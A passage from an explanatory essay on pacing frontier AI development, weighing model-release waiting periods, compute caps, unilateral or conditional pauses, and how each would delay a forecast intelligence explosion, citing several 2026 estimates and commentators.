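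| 15 percent cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion arrives about a year later |

The superintelligence figures come from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), the estimate for the cap comes from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), and the rest come from Lifland. These estimates don't independently confirm one another, since Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model and the others come from the project itself. They are also part of a forecast of very fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect full automation of AI research in 2027, partly because METR estimated in November that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as before.

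Delaying every model sets AI back by more than the length of one delay, because each model also starts helping with its successor a little late. The effect is still modest, since researchers can use the previous model, which is only slightly worse, in the meantime.

Amodei aptly compares the waiting period to a control rod, the device that kept Fermi's reactor from running away. A fixed wait matters little when a new model takes months to build, but it would matter a lot if AI could build one in a week. In terms of Ord's theorem, a strict wait sets a minimum generation time, which rules out a vertical asymptote, though growth could still be extremely fast.

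In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is unimpressed by a wait of 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach the decisive level of capability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 12 weeks.

Any company that slows down alone also has to consider its rivals. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he considers a complete halt neither feasible nor desirable. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a conditional pause, in which one company stops capabilities training, moves its staff to safety and products, and resumes if the others don't follow. Lifland believes it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. Amodei estimates that American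 companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown that long would almost certainly need China's agreement.

Any later explosions might be easier to interrupt than the first. A company can run a software loop inside its own data centres, where outsiders see little of it. A loop through chip factories, mines and power stations would need land, permits and suppliers in several countries, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres. Governments that failed to slow the first explosion could still block the second, provided they still controlled the land, permits and suppliers it needed.
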